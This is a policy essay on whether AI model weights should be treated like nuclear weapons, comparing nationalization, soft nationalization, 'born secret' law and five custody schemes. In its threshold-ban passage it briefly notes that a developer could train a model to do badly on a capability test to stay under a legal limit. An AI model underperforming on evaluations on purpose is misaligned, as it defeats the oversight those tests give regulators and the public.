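Others reject the nuclear comparison itself. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the comparison puts too much weight on weapons and raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a similar argument about chips, saying that he recommends his company's products to his family but doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody. Huang also has a financial reason to reject the comparison, because Nvidia sells the chips that export controls restrict.

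Anthropic's Jack Clark offered a more useful analogy in an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson. He described a model as a factory that can produce anything, so society has to decide which of its products people may buy. On this view the weights are production equipment, and a weapon is one of the things they might produce. A state might reasonably require a license for a factory that could make nerve gas on request, but closing the factory would also stop everything else it makes.

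The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists private leadership among the features that set AI apart from nuclear weapons. The US government paid for the bomb program and could claim ownership of the results from the start. Private investors paid for most leading AI models, so the state would have to buy them, take them or bargain for access. Private funding therefore makes state control more expensive, but it doesn't show whether that control is necessary.

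Iskander Rehman, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, finds the comparison partly useful but identifies two flaws in it. After the first Soviet nuclear test, aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive traces from the air, and some senior American officials still doubted the result. No such filter will reveal that a rival has trained a superintelligence. Rehman also notes that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, whereas AI safety includes controlling a system that might not do what its owner intends. Dividing ownership, custody and authority among people does not help control such a system.

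### Public ownership

Some people would go further than terms and vetoes and have the public own the technology. Charles Jennings called for nationalizing "key parts of AI" in a 2023 essay that Portside carried. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed putting half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued for putting more than half in public hands. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) replied that elites could also keep control of a publicly owned industry.

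Owning stock in a company would give the government only weak control over its models. The company would still own the weights and keep them in its data centers, and shareholders have no right to run them. A large enough stake might let the government choose directors, but the government would also profit whenever the company did well. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) suggests that AI billionaires may be open to the plan because they expect favorable policies worth more than the stock they give up.

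In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders prefer to nationalize the operation itself. They would split each company in two, moving research to public bodies like the national laboratories and turning the data centers into regulated utilities. They would also bring salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave.

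Pay is the weak point of that plan. Lockwood (2024), responding to an earlier proposal in *A critique of the call for public AI*, said the field has no "more affordable mission-driven staff". The nuclear laboratories deal with this problem by having a contractor employ the scientists, so many federal pay rules do not apply. Schneier and Sanders cite the national laboratories as their model but leave out employment through a contractor, which helps the laboratories recruit.

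Alexander Hartley described the nuclear arrangement more exactly in a *Boston Review* essay that Tanglao (2024) quotes. The government was the owner and left most operations to others, while the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) "controlled the core and had all the leverage". That was true of the late 1940s, but by 1959 the AEC had handed most of the stockpile to the military. Hartley concedes that presidential control of nuclear weapons has been terribly dangerous, and asks whether anyone would feel safer if private companies had held that power.

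He asks who should have decisive power. Most other advocates of public ownership cite jobs, wealth and democratic control. These may be good reasons for the state to own a model, but they would apply equally to a model with no military use, so they cannot show that the weights are a weapon.

### Soft nationalization

Formal takeover is the last stage of the process described in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026. Its author expects "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control over privately owned companies by degrees:

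1. **Visibility.** Companies report on their models, computing clusters and security incidents.
2. **Conditional permission.** The government gains a say over releases, customers and risky uses.
3. **Operational integration.** Companies develop some models in secure facilities, and the government gets priority in the use of chips and power.
4. **Hard nationalization.** The government takes over a company, probably only after the earlier measures fail or a crisis occurs.

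A dangerous new capability, a training run that officials learned of too late, growing military dependence or a Chinese breakthrough could speed up this process. The author expects the result to resemble the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. China has less need to seize a company because it has more ways to direct its companies without owning them. A takeover might also drive away the engineers it wants.

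Reporting rules and release permits leave an AI model with the company that made it, whereas a missile passes to the state on delivery. Even the secure facilities of the third stage would change who possesses a model only if the company kept no copy elsewhere.

The author also argues that when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, it conceded "the central premise behind state control". That overstates the concession, because a company can decide that a product is too dangerous for general sale without agreeing that the state should have custody of it. But the decision does make it harder for the company to object when officials want a say in who gets the product.

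Rehman describes a more reciprocal arrangement, based on work by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre. Companies would give the government more insight into their models and faster access to them. In return, the government might share intelligence about foreign adversaries or let companies use Energy Department sites with enough electricity for large data centers. Using these sites could also make it easier for the government to take custody of the models later, because it would already own the land and control who enters.

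### When weights might be "born secret"

Part of nuclear law may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* applies to AI the rule that nuclear weapons information is secret from its creation. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources, but the government argued that he had combined the facts in a way nobody had disclosed before. A judge temporarily blocked publication.

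By the same reasoning, a model that produced instructions for a nuclear bomb might be communicating Restricted Data even if it had learned only from public documents. Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the answers may be secret if a company runs the model itself and can filter what it produces. But if the company publishes the weights and users can extract the information, the weights may have been secret since training. Officials who suspected a problem could subpoena the developer.

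Even then, the weights would legally be data about a nuclear weapon, not a weapon. The Atomic Energy Act controls who may receive such data but allows some companies to have it. The Act also covers only nuclear information, so Congress would have to create a new category for a model that found flaws in hospital software.

The *Progressive* case also suggests that secrecy is hard to enforce, since the government dropped the case later in 1979 after other writers published similar information. Zhang and Henderson themselves wonder whether secrecy is the right tool if widely available models can reconstruct the secrets.

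### Five ways to divide a model

The proposals can be reduced to five schemes, which assign the roles as follows:

| Scheme | Who possesses the weights | Who has authority over use | Who is able to use them | Who makes the next version | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned model run by a contractor | The contractor's staff, at a state site | The state | The contractor's staff and users the state admits | The contractor, for the state | Only what the state permits |
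| Delivered copy | The state or its cloud provider; the company keeps the original | The state for its copy; the company for the original | Both | The company | Continues |
| Shared keys | Whoever stores the encrypted copies | State and company jointly | Neither alone, if no readable copy exists | The company, on locked machines | Continues while both agree |
| State veto over release | The company | The company internally; the state decides who else may have access | The company, then approved customers | The company | Begins after approval |
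| Ban above a threshold | The state | The state | The state and its operators | The state or its contractors | Weaker models, or a state-run service |

A delivered copy of the model under an "all lawful uses" clause can satisfy someone who only wants the military to be free of a supplier's conditions. But the company still has the weights, so someone who believes the weights are a weapon needs a state-owned model, a ban, or a system of shared keys that works much better than current hardware allows.

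Suppose a company trains a model that can find serious flaws in almost any software. Hospitals want to use it to fix their record systems and medical devices before criminals attack them. The military wants to use it to protect its own networks and break into other countries'. These aims can conflict because a hospital and a foreign army may use the same program, and once its maker fixes a flaw, the military can no longer exploit it.

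The case is close to a real one. The Cairo Review article cites June 2026 reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In an April summary for Stratechery, Ben Thompson wrote that there were reasons to doubt Anthropic's account of how dangerous Mythos was, but that there were deeper concerns if the company was right. The retained copy of a model like this matters a great deal.

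**A state-owned model run by a contractor.** The contractor's staff would run the model at a government site, much as Triad runs Los Alamos. The military could use it on the government's order, and hospitals would apply to an agency to have their software scanned. Hospitals might wait a long time if the military wanted to leave a flaw unpatched. OODA Loop similarly complains that the AEC put weapons ahead of civilian electricity. Congress could put a civilian agency in charge of the hospital service and set a deadline for reporting flaws, though the AEC's decline suggests that such an agency would need its own staff.

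The greater obstacle is cost. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and investors were discussing trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026. Buying one company at that price would cost as much as five years of the $200 billion annual federal research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders cite. They would wait for the companies to fail in the market, which would lower the price but leave investors to determine when the government could buy.

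The government could instead pay for a new model and claim the weights by contract from the start. It could also take a copy of an existing model, and would probably owe less than for taking the model outright because the company could keep selling its own copy. But the company would still have the weights, so this would not satisfy anyone who thinks private possession is the problem.

If the company delivered a copy of the model to the military, the military would run it on its own network and would not have to tell the company which systems it was examining. This scheme would disturb commercial use less than any other, because hospitals could buy the same model from the company immediately, and those sales would help pay for the next version.

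The objection is that the company could use its original to break into networks, and so could anyone who stole it. Defenders of the scheme can reply that unauthorized hacking is a crime and that a large company has a great deal to lose. This answer is reasonable for the company's leaders, but less so for a disloyal employee or a foreign intelligence service.

With **shared keys**, even the company's own copy of the model would be encrypted, and protected chips would run it only after the state and the company had each released part of a key. The two could approve the hospital service a month at a time. The same key would unlock the model whether it was used to repair a hospital's network or to attack someone else's, so the approved software would also have to limit which systems the model could reach.

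Either party could cut off the other's use of the model at a bad moment. The company could shut the military out during a war, and the government could close the hospital service during an unrelated dispute. A third key holder, such as a court, would reduce this risk. If any two of the three could unlock the model, the government and the court could keep the military's copy running without the company, and the company and the court could do the same for hospitals. The arrangement would still depend on judges acting quickly and on the company never having had a readable copy.

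Under a state veto over release, the company would keep the model and submit it for testing. Officials might approve its use in hospitals first, and the military could try it during the tests. But employees could use the model for weeks before anyone outside the company knew what it could do. The usual reply is that reporting and inspection should also cover the company's internal use, as they would in the early stages of soft nationalization.

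A veto can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When the government restricted Mythos and Fable in June, any hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it overnight. In a later one-line summary in Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, Thompson wrote that the administration was very likely wrong about Fable but held Anthropic responsible for the outcome. To avoid such interruptions, a hospital could download an open model, including a Chinese one, which the veto would not cover.

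Under a ban, a company would have to hand a model's weights over to the government or delete them once the model crossed a threshold set by law. Hospitals could then use a government service or a weaker model. The company would probably demand compensation in this case too, since it had paid to develop the model.

Inspectors can measure plutonium by weight, but nobody has a comparable unit for the ability to find software flaws. Suppose Congress set the limit at 80 percent on a standard test, and a model whose weights were already public scored 79. Someone could push that model past the limit by giving it better tools, without changing its weights, and a developer could train a new model to do badly on the test. Having an agency use several tests and secret questions would lead to fewer mistakes than writing a fixed number into a statute, but companies would find it harder to know in advance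 whether they were breaking the law.

The limit would also go out of date. Schneier and Sanders say open and Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading American ones, so if the government seized a model in January, an equally capable one might be freely available by summer. Supporters of a ban can reply that a few months would be enough time to fix the worst flaws in hospital software, provided the government told the hospitals what it had found. That would justify temporary custody of one model, a much smaller measure than the permanent ban on private nuclear weapons.
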